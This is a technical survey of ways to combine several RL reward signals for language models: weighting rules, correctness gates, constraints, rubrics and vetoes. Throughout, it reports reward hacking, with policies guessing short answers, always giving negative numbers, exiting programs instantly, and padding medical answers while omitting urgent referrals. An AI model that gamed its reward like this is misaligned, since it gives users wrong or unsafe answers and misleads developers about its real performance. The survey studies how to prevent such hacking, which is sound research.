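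Suppose accuracy, format and length are pass-or-fail rewards with steady averages of 0.25 for accuracy and 0.95 for each of the other two. With the settings for the mathematics runs ($k_s = k_p = 5$, $\lambda = 1$), accuracy gets a weight of 2.73 and the other two get 0.14 each. A correct answer that fails both other checks earns 2.73, and a wrong answer that passes both earns 0.27. With a weight of 1 on each reward, the correct answer would earn 1 and the wrong answer would earn 2.

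The next table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It averaged 55.9% before training.

| Weights | GRPO | GDPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 37.5% | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| DRBO, inverse rule | 43.5% | 43.0% | 55.7% |
| DRBO, delta rule | 51.2% | 51.4% | 49.6% |
| Three signals | 60.7% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Only the three-signal method improved on the untrained model, and it did so with every algorithm. Equal weights lowered accuracy by 18 points under GRPO but by less than 2 under PPO. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences in the table may be noise.

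The inverse rule helped under GRPO but hurt under GDPO, where format and length reached 99.6% while accuracy fell to 43.0%. The formula may adjust the weights too little. With the averages from the example, and ignoring the sampling term, it gives accuracy a weight of 1.31 and the other two heads 0.84 each. A wrong answer that passes the other two checks then earns 1.69, still more than the 1.31 earned by a correct answer that fails them.

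The higher accuracy came with lower format and length scores. Under GRPO, the average format score fell from 94.4% with equal weights to 70.2% with the three signals, and the length score fell from 94.2% to 69.3%. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, so more responses hit the 3,000-token limit before closing the required tags and lose both the format and length rewards. Averaged over all three criteria, equal weights scored higher, at 75.4% against 66.8%, so the adaptive method is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length.

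This leaves open whether a large fixed weight on accuracy would work as well. The closest test used fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two checks, and reached 45.9% accuracy. But with these weights, a correct answer that fails both other checks gets the same reward as a wrong answer that passes both. A slightly larger weight on accuracy would break the tie, so this baseline is weaker than it could have been. The adaptive method reached 57.4% when it started from the same weights, and 60.2% when the preference for accuracy was built into it throughout training.

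The default settings were also the best that Yuan and colleagues tried. The other settings gave between 54.5% and 59.1%, which is far above equal weights under GRPO but not always above the untrained model.

### Where the grader also supplies the reward

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer questions with citations. In one example, the policy cited a document containing the correct answer, the name Rob Davies, but wrote about the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave the name. It earned a valid citation reward without answering the question.

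Compared with equal weights, the adaptive weights raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average correctness across two datasets from 37.4% to 65.7%, and its citation quality from 81.0% to 85.4%. Most of the gain in correctness came from one dataset, ELI5, where a language model judged whether each answer supported a set of reference claims. The training reward used the same kind of check, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that pass it.

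The problem is greater in the open-ended test, where no program can check the answers. The reward model ArmoRM scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence during training and then graded the final policies, so a policy that exploited ArmoRM would also have scored well. Adaptive weights raised the overall score from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama. The three scores tend to rise together, which leaves little imbalance to correct.

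### Weighting by headroom or by spread

Two other methods from 2026 use simpler signals. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each head's standardised advantage by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the head's average score, rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. A head near its maximum therefore has little influence. With $\gamma = 0$, this is GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes each head's weight proportional to the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean. For a pass-or-fail head with average $\mu$, this is $\sqrt{(1-\mu)/\mu}$, which also falls as the average rises. If correctness averages 0.4 and length 0.95, correctness gets 6.4 times the weight of length under the first rule with $\gamma = 0.75$, and 5.3 times under the second.

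Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the two rules on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rewards for correctness and length. The length reward was full up to 1,024 tokens and fell to zero at 2,048. The results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Weight by spread | 47.4% | 855 |
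| Weight by headroom, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9% | 856 |

Weighting by headroom cut length by about 60% with no loss of accuracy. Its accuracy was 2 points higher than the untrained model's, but its own two training runs differed by at least that much. The exponent $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between correctness and length. On held-out problems similar to the training problems, raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased the average correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the average length reward from 0.986 to 0.899.

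He, Bi and colleagues report smaller gains. On a tool-calling benchmark, their rule improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points over GRPO or GDPO with equal weights. On summaries graded out of 20 by a language model, it added 0.6 points under GRPO and 0.3 under GDPO, but the same model graded the summaries in both training and evaluation. The rule added less than 3% to training time, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added about 160% to 190%.

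### When the main reward is not the one that lags

All of these rules except DRBO's delta rule favor low-scoring heads, whether main or auxiliary. In the mathematics runs, accuracy soon had the lowest score, so it received the extra weight, as the developers wanted. In He, Bi and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while the format reward was still low, so their rule shifted weight toward format.

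That shift can make an easy reward more dangerous. The earlier example had six long correct answers, one long wrong answer and one short wrong guess. If that group is the whole batch, correctness averages 0.75 and brevity 0.125. With separate standardisation and equal weights, the guess has an advantage of 0.91 and each correct answer 0.20. Weighting by headroom with $\gamma = 0.75$ raises the guess's advantage to 1.78 and lowers each correct answer's to −0.14, so training discourages the correct answers. DeepSeek-R1-7B had a similar imbalance on AIME before training, with 55.4% of its answers correct but only 14.4% within Liu and colleagues' length limit. Developers can compensate by giving the main head a larger starting weight, but a gate on correctness gives the guess no reward at all.

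Errors in a reward head can also distort the weights these rules assign. A head that overrates responses loses weight as its average rises, which limits the damage if it is an auxiliary head but reduces the pressure for real correctness if it is the main one. A head that underrates responses gains weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested underrating by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed subset of responses, regardless of their actual length. With about 10% of responses affected, correctness changed by less than half a point under every method. With about 30% affected, it fell by 5.9 points under GDPO, 2.3 when weighting by spread and 2.1 when weighting by headroom with $\gamma = 0.75$. It fell by 10.2 points under a method that weights by variance, which erased nearly all of that method's gain from training. Each figure comes from one run. The policy could not easily learn to trigger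 these errors, so the test provides little evidence about deliberate exploitation.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate policy for each reward instead of merging the rewards before each update. They also train a "negative" policy to produce responses that fail on at least one reward. All the policies share a network and differ in a learned prefix. To choose each token, the method adds the logits of the reward-specific policies, with adjustable weights, and subtracts those of the negative policy.

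The tests used science questions with rewards for correctness and format. The table shows how often answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, were both correct and in the right format.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 10.5% |
| GRPO on the sum | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| GRPO on the product | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| GDPO | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Combined policies | 28.4% | 25.7% |

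The product did better than the sum with one model and much worse with the other. For DeepSeek-R1, most of the gain from combining policies came from format, which rose from 17.0% under the sum to 81.3%, while accuracy rose only from 29.5% to 33.0%. Format is usually the easy reward, but it was harder for this model to learn than accuracy.

Merging policies does not fully avoid the problem of merging rewards. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, the combined policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a KL penalty and a second penalty for failing on any reward. This second penalty discourages answers that earn only the easy reward, but how strongly depends on a weight that developers still have to choose.

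## A direct comparison of combination rules on the same tasks

Most experiments so far have compared one new rule with a sum of the rewards. Li and colleagues instead trained the same models on the same problems under about ten rules, including their own, *trust-anchored gating*, which comes with a procedure for choosing the reward that controls the gate.

### Four easy rewards

The main reward was always correctness, checked by a program. Li and colleagues paired it with one of four easy rewards, two for mathematics and two for programming:

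- Brevity pays for a response of under 200 tokens. Short correct solutions exist.
- The negative-answer reward pays if the final answer is below zero, as it should be on only about 5% of the problems. It copies a flaw that Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built into a checker, which accepted any negative number as correct.
- Speed pays for a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds.
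- Instant exit pays for a program that ends within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

Brevity and speed are valid but easy reward heads, while the other two imitate a flawed one. The main models were Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, trained for 500 GRPO steps with a 512-token limit on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,498 held-out mathematics problems. Li and colleagues estimate the noise at about two percentage points.

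| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Correctness alone | 31.0 | 50.3 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| Equal sum | 11.9 | 20.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 49.2 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | 12.5 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Minimum | 12.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 3.7 |
| Lagrangian | 12.7 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
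| Separate normalisation (MO-GRPO) | 13.7 | 20.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Easy reward dropped at random | 16.6 | 20.3 | 2.8 | 48.8 |
| Equal sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 13.5 | 20.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Equal sum, KL penalty of 1 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Gate | 28.2 | 43.8 | 31.4 | 51.0 |

The reference is the same model trained for the same number of steps on correctness alone. When brevity was added as a reward, most rules kept between 0.38 and 0.44 of the reference's correctness, while the gate kept 0.91 with the smaller model and 0.87 with the larger one.

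The collapsed policies had stopped solving problems. With the brevity reward, they printed only an answer template containing a guessed number, about nine tokens long. In one published example with the negative-answer reward, the policy wrote a sentence of pseudo-reasoning followed by a negative constant.

The programming runs compared only sums, separate normalisation and the gate, with similar results. Policies trained on a sum printed a constant without reading the input, or exited at once. In the instant-exit setting, the larger model solved 10.8% of problems within four attempts under the equal sum, 58.5% under the gate and 59.3% when trained on correctness alone. The sum did less damage with the speed reward, where it produced programs that were both correct and faster than a human solution 20.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the gate and 16.4% for correctness alone.

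The log-sigmoid sum reduces to an equal sum here, so its run only repeats the equal-sum run and doesn't test the log-sigmoid rule on learned scores.

### What the gate did and didn't fix

The gate shortened responses by 33% with the smaller model and 44% with the larger one, compared with training on correctness alone. The size of the brevity bonus made little difference. The smaller model's correctness stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% across a sixteenfold range of bonus sizes.

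However, 39% of the smaller model's responses under the gate were short and wrong, up from 7% under correctness alone, although the overall error rate rose by only three points. The gate gives these responses no reward, but it doesn't penalise them more than long wrong ones.

The token limit probably encouraged guessing. Before training, the smaller model's responses averaged 479 tokens, close to the limit of 512, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer. A nine-token guess was right about 12% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the untrained model. Early in training, a policy could therefore improve its correctness by guessing, even apart from the brevity reward.

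### Policies that a rule ranks higher but training misses

Li and colleagues' reported rates show whether a rule scored its collapsed policy higher than the alternative or training missed a higher-scoring policy. For each of three rules, the next table compares the rule's scores for two policies of the larger model, one trained on that rule and one trained on the gate.

| Rule, with brevity | Policy trained on this rule | Policy trained on the gate |
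|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The equal sum gives the collapsed policy a higher score than the gated one. The weighted sum and the minimum both score the gated policy much higher, but training with either rule never produced it.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the **minimum** rewards only responses that are both correct and short. The untrained larger model wrote such a response 0.3% of the time, whereas a bare guess is rewarded about a fifth of the time, so guessing was the first large improvement available. Because a long correct answer gets no reward, a policy can't first learn to solve the problems and then learn to be brief, as it can under the gate.

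With the negative-answer reward, the minimum can be above zero only on the 5% of problems whose answer is negative. On the rest, every response earns zero, so a habit of giving negative answers doesn't lower the reward. The larger model learned this habit and gave negative answers 76% of the time. The smaller model didn't, and reached 21.5% correctness, apparently by learning slowly from the few problems where it could earn a reward. This doesn't conflict with the good results for the minimum over ensembles, because ensemble members all score the same quality.

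With the negative-answer reward, the **weighted sum** kept the larger model at 49.2%, but with the same weights the smaller model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the easy reward with the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended at 2% to 3% correctness. This fits the two-reward model, in which a small weight on the easy reward gives little protection on hard problems, because a weaker model finds more problems hard. With the brevity reward, the 0.9 weight on correctness failed at both model sizes.

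### How the Lagrangian was set up

Li and colleagues' Lagrangian rule maximises correctness while requiring at least half of all responses to earn the easy reward. They describe it as a port of Moskovitz and colleagues' method, but it doesn't use proxy points. Its multiplier also can't go below zero, unlike the one in ξ-PPO, the best of the original versions, so the rule doesn't discourage the policy from exceeding the required half.

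The multiplier starts at 0.5 and changes at each step by 0.05 times the gap between the 50% floor and the share of responses that are short. At first only about 2% are short, so the multiplier rises by 0.024 per step. If that continued for 21 steps, it would pass 1 and a short wrong answer would earn more than a long correct one. Once most responses are short, the multiplier falls to zero, which leaves correctness as the only reward. By then real solutions are too rare for training to bring them back, so the smaller model ended at 12.7%, compared with 31.0% when it was trained on correctness alone from the start.

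Two other teams got good results by setting up the constraint differently. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maximises correctness subject to a limit on average length. Its penalty is zero for any response within the token budget $B$ and grows in proportion to the excess. The penalty's multiplier is capped at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed, so a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. When the team used a penalty that also favoured shorter responses below the budget, the responses became extremely short.

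Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, put the floor on correctness and minimised length. They reduced a question's token limit only if the model had answered it correctly at least 80% of the time in the previous round, and otherwise restored the full limit. Output length fell by 65% and accuracy rose by 15% on average over five benchmarks. Both teams allowed answers far longer than 200 tokens, so their tasks were easier in that respect. But neither design rewards a short wrong answer more than a long correct one, which suggests that the port's floor on the easy reward was a large part of its problem.

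The port adds the weighted rewards before GRPO standardises them, which may also be a problem. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that changing one multiplier in this setup also changes the influence of the other rewards. It reports that the multipliers are steadier when each reward is standardised before being added.

### KL penalties and a third reward

Adding a KL penalty didn't make the equal sum work. At a strength of 0.01 the policy collapsed as before, and at 1 it stayed so close to the starting model that it learned almost nothing. Li and colleagues didn't try any strength in between, so a moderate penalty might still have helped.

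They also trained with correctness, brevity and the negative-answer reward together. When the three rewards are summed with equal weight, a short, negative, wrong answer earns 2 and a long, correct one earns 1. The policies first learned to give short answers and then switched to negative ones, ending at 1.6% correctness with the smaller model and 1.8% with the larger. Dropping easy rewards at random gave the same figures, although it had protected the larger model when the negative-answer reward was the only easy one. With the gate, correctness reached 25.5% and 45.2%, or 0.82 and 0.90 of the reference. Many answers became shorter, but negative answers were no more common than in training on correctness alone.

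### Larger and different models

The pattern held for Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with the negative-answer reward. Both reached about 77% when trained on correctness alone. The gate matched that, while every sum, constraint and minimum ended at 12% or less.

The results for brevity were less clear. On Llama, where a short answer meant under 128 tokens, several rules avoided the collapse because the models learned to reason within the limit. The Lagrangian kept correctness above 60% on both models, and the minimum kept it between 55% and 62%. The gate reached 65.7% on the smaller model and 62.7% on the larger, well below the 76.6% from rewarding correctness alone. When a model can solve the problems briefly, it loses much less correctness under the other rules, so the gate has a smaller advantage.

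A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took longer to fail. With the negative-answer reward, the equal sum stayed within 2% of the reference for most of training and then fell to 4.4%, so the failure would not have appeared in a shorter run. With the brevity reward, the median response length dropped to nine tokens early on, recovered, and kept oscillating. That run ended at 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for the gate and 70.8% for correctness alone.

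Accuracy alone can also barely reveal a collapse. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on the harder problems they had used for Qwen, the reference reached only 20.1% accuracy. The equal sum scored 17.2% with eight-token guesses, and the gate scored 17.9%.

### Evidence from a search agent

The nearest independent test of a correctness gate is in Luv Verma's *What Broke & Why*, which trains a search agent. After the collapse under a five-part sum, Verma multiplied the four behavioral terms by $f\,\sigma(f)$, where $f$ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The multiplier acts as a gradual gate, rising from 0 for a completely wrong answer to 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a full match. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking, but warns that it would fail on tasks where the overlap is almost always zero, because the multiplier would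 then almost always be zero too.

Verma also tried four versions of separate normalisation, and none beat the gated reward, although one ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable. Ichihara and colleagues had found separate normalisation more stable than plain GRPO on translation and instruction following. Verma argues that it gave contradictory signals in his case because his agent's rewards were strongly correlated.

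Unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, training on the main reward alone, which for Verma's agent was answer overlap, also collapsed, as the agent made more and more pointless searches. The auxiliary rewards were therefore useful in their own right, which Li and colleagues' artificial rewards were never meant to be. The evidence for the gate is weaker on accuracy, because two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference.

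### Choosing the reward to trust

A gate needs one reward to control it, which Li and colleagues call the *anchor*. They choose it with short trial runs:

1. Train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone, for 300 steps.
2. Sample responses from each trained copy and measure how much more probable they have become than under the starting model. The average log-ratio per token is the copy's *drift*.
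3. Make the reward with the smallest drift the anchor, discard the copies and start the real training from the original model.

The idea is that an exploit is usually very different from the model's ordinary output, so training on a reward that encourages one moves the policy far from the starting model. It matters that the responses are sampled from the trained copy, because the starting model almost never shows the exploit. If a habit grows from one response in a million to one in twenty, the KL divergence is at least 0.49 when measured on the trained copy's responses, but can be as low as 0.05 when measured on the starting model's.

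| Drift per token | Easy reward, 1.7B | Correctness, 1.7B | Easy reward, 4B | Correctness, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 3.47 | 0.29 | 4.18 | 1.01 |
| Negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 1.46 | 0.52 |
| Speed | 0.82 | 0.069 | 0.69 | 0.040 |
| Instant exit | 1.11 | 0.069 | 0.82 | 0.040 |

Correctness won all eight comparisons, by the smallest margin for negative answers with the larger model. There the correctness run drifted by 0.52, compared with 1.01 in the brevity comparison, although both runs apparently trained the same model on the same reward. Drift might therefore vary by a factor of two between repeated trials.

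Dividing drift by response length may also have decided the brevity comparisons. At the end of the main runs, the smaller model's responses averaged 9 tokens under the equal sum with brevity and 328 under correctness alone. If the trial runs ended at similar lengths, total drift per response was about 31 for brevity and 95 for correctness, and brevity would have become the anchor without the division.

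### When the main reward is itself flawed

The correctness check was accurate in all of these trials. If the main reward were instead a flawed learned model, the procedure could err in either direction.

If the flaw rewards something the starting model rarely writes, such as a particular phrase, a policy trained on the main reward alone may learn to produce it and drift a long way. An easy auxiliary reward such as brevity could then become the anchor, which would favor guessing. If the flaw rewards something ordinary, such as long or agreeable answers, the drift may be small. The flawed head would then become the anchor, and the gate would release reward based on its inflated scores. A bias toward length would even make a head more likely to become the anchor, because longer responses spread the same total drift over more tokens.

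Wang, Joshi and colleagues' experiments show that a policy can exploit a reward with almost no extra drift. In one experiment, the prompt contained the correct answer to each problem, disguised as an ID number, and the policy learned to copy it. The KL divergence from the starting model rose about as much as in a clean run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and they assume that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut.

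If the starting model already passes a format check 99% of the time, training on that check alone barely changes the policy, so format could easily beat correctness in the choice of anchor. With format as the anchor and equal bonuses for correctness and brevity, a well-formatted answer earns two-thirds of the full reward whether it is long and correct or short and wrong, just as it would under the equal sum that the gate was meant to replace.

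Developers usually know which reward measures the main task, so they can name it by hand and avoid these errors without extra computation. The trial runs may be more useful for inspection, because reading what each copy writes after training on one reward can reveal an exploit before the rewards are combined.

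## Experiments with rubrics of many criteria

When no program can check an answer, developers can give a language-model judge a *rubric*, a checklist written for that prompt. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, so one judge supplies many reward heads, often 20 or 30. The usual combination rule is a normalised weighted sum, which divides the weight of the criteria a response meets by the total weight available. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfall types. Its instructions for writing rubrics describe an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but under a weighted sum the omission only lowers the score.

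### One missed criterion and four easy ones

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old has a fever, which at that age needs urgent medical attention. The rubric gives 40 points for telling the parent to see a doctor today. It gives 15 points each for listing warning signs, explaining how to take a temperature, advising on feeding and using a reassuring tone. Response A tells the parent to see a doctor today and lists the warning signs. Response B doesn't tell the parent to see a doctor but meets the other four criteria. Response C is B without the feeding advice.

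| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| Two all-or-nothing groups | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| One all-or-nothing group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing without the referral | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The sum ranks B above A because B's points on the easy criteria outweigh the missing referral. The second rule, *conjunctive grouping*, puts the referral and the warning signs in one group and the other three criteria in another, and gives points for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. A now scores higher than B, but B still gets 45 points without the referral. The feeding advice is also now worth 45 points instead of 15, because it completes a group. Putting all the criteria in a single group, which is a logical AND, gives all three responses zero, so comparing them provides no training signal for GRPO. The last rule is a gate on the essential criterion.

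### Why compensation pays

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures how much damage this compensation does in Qwen3 models trained on medical rubrics with GRPO. It reports two scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. *Coverage* is the score on rubrics like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

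With a weighted sum, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and its answers became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required the referral to be easy to find. A language model applied these criteria, but it agreed with physicians almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

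The incentive follows from the formula. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $W$ is the total weight, its expected reward is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{W}\, p_i.$$

Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much as a correct decision about urgency, and the policy can already write the reminder. This argument is about what the reward favors and doesn't prove what the policy will learn, but it implies a prediction that the researchers could test before training.

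One experiment measured how edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase. Adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference.

Grouping the same criteria removed the reward for naming an item (a change of −0.3), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8. Many groups had probably failed already for other reasons, so their scores could not fall further. If the criteria in a group are independent, meeting one of them adds, on average, the group's weight times the probability of meeting all the others. In a group of eight equally weighted criteria, that is 8% of the group's weight if the policy meets each of the others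 70% of the time, and 48% if it meets each 90% of the time. With a sum, it is 12.5% in both cases. Compared with summing, grouping therefore weakens the incentive while the policy is poor and strengthens it when the policy is close to completing a group.

### Changing only the combination rule

The next table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
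|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |

For the overall score, the judge read the whole checklist and rated the response from 1 to 10. The paper's own method, ProRubric, produces the rewritten groups. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and adds a *failure clause*, which names a fault that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

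Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and 38% of the loss in overall score. Shorter answers recovered almost none. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. The combination rule therefore caused a substantial part of the loss.

The results don't show that a strict AND is the best alternative. An overall score isn't an AND, and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3. Under all of these rules, no criterion earns its own separate reward. All of them also left the model's appropriateness well below where it started. One reason in ProRubric's case is that the group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward. Its answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800.

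Using one large group made rewards sparser. In about two-thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared, all responses received the same reward, which may explain the lower coverage.

How much changing the rule helps also depends on the criteria. In science, where criteria often require a particular derivation, rules that kept the criteria separate or only regrouped them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. In creative and other writing tasks, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so compensation is not always harmful.

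### Why reweighting is difficult

In the fever example, giving the referral more than 45 points would make A beat B. The actual experiment tripled the weight of the critical criteria and removed the weight of duplicates and formatting, but this brought no benefit. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical. If all criteria started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with about 38% of the total weight, so the others could still outweigh them.

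A criterion's actual influence may also differ from its stated weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give continuous scores, based on how much higher a probability the judge assigns to "yes" than to "no". If meeting one criterion raises its score by 30 on average and meeting another raises its score by 10, the first has three times the influence under equal weights. With Mistral-7B as the judge, these increases averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

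Equalising the criteria's score gaps lowered the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two responses, which ranked responses more accurately than the other methods they compared. This limit stops one extreme score from deciding the ranking, but many easy criteria can still outweigh a critical one.

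*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses that problem with a dependency graph, so that a response earns less for meeting a criterion if it fails a prerequisite. This is more flexible than all-or-nothing groups, but a person or model must identify the dependencies correctly.

### Gates on essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, gate the reward for answering questions about images. The reward is zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it gets partial credit (at least 0.5 but less than 1) on two or more. Otherwise it earns the weighted sum. This gate withholds the entire reward, whereas the gates on a checkable answer in earlier experiments withheld only the auxiliary reward.

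With the gate, a response that fails an essential criterion gains nothing from meeting additional easy ones. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model trained this way on each of three datasets averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% across 15 benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer gave 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4%. The full system also added detailed criteria and programs to check them, so the gate's own contribution is unclear.

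The method rescales scores within each group of responses before it applies the gate, so whether a response passes can depend on the other responses' scores. Suppose the threshold used for rescaling is 0.5 and a group's scores on an essential criterion range from 0.4 to 0.95. A response with a score of 0.6 then drops to 0.36 after rescaling and earns nothing, although its original score was above 0.5.

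A gate also makes a judging error change the reward more. If the judge wrongly credits response B with the missing referral, B's reward rises from 60 to 100 under the sum and from 0 to 100 under the gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested their judge on deliberately faulty responses. It gave undeserved credit 11.5% of the time when the response had no final answer and 18.0% when the response was designed to fool it. Without programs to check the values that the judge extracted, those rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%.

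### Vetoes

A *veto* sets the reward to zero when a response violates a particular criterion. This is the same arithmetic as a strict gate, but developers mostly use vetoes to forbid faults rather than to require essential content. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), for example, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) looked through early training runs for responses with unusually high rewards and sorted the exploits they found into recurring patterns. They then wrote a rubric to detect these patterns and used it as a veto. They report that adding this rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training. However, the rubric covers only the patterns they had found.

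In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) update the vetoes throughout training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer from a stronger model. If the response meets a criterion only superficially, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a veto. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the criterion required only "a script", and the policy wrote a Python program. The judge then added a veto that required a broadcast script.

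They also tested the same kind of anti-exploit criteria without the veto, as ordinary terms in the average. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two benchmarks of general instructions.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
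| Vetoes without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |

The veto did better than averaging on both benchmarks. When ten equally weighted criteria are averaged, violating one lowers the reward by only a tenth, and the exploit may gain more than that on the other criteria.

The last row shows the harm unreliable vetoes can do. Without a reference answer, an outside judge agreed with only 65.3% of the decisions about exploitation, down from 95.2% with one, and the InfoBench score fell below the fixed rubric's. Even rare errors add up when there are many vetoes. If a judge falsely reports each of ten violations 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 40% of faultless responses earn zero. If the ten scores were averaged instead, faultless responses would lose only 5% of their reward on average.

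### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the weighted sum but omit a random share of the criteria at each training step. They omit the same criteria for every response to a prompt, so the responses' scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

In the fever example, omitting two of the five criteria leaves ten possible rubrics. A beats B under the six that include the referral, and B beats A under the other four. When no criteria are omitted, B always wins. B still has the higher average score across the ten rubrics, but its lead falls from 5 points to 3, before dividing by the weight of the remaining criteria.

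This holds in general. Let $f$ be the probability of omitting each criterion, $u_i$ the amount by which response $i$ beats its group's average under the full rubric, and $\delta_{ki}$ the same difference on criterion $k$ alone. Before GRPO standardises the scores, the new difference has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u_i \quad \text{and} \quad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{ki}^2.$$

Omission therefore shrinks every response's average advantage by the same factor, but adds the most noise to an advantage that rests on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow exploits, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Standardisation can also change the outcome. If A and B are the only two responses in a group, their GRPO advantages depend only on which one scores higher at each step, so training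 would favour A. With other weights, it could favour the worse response.

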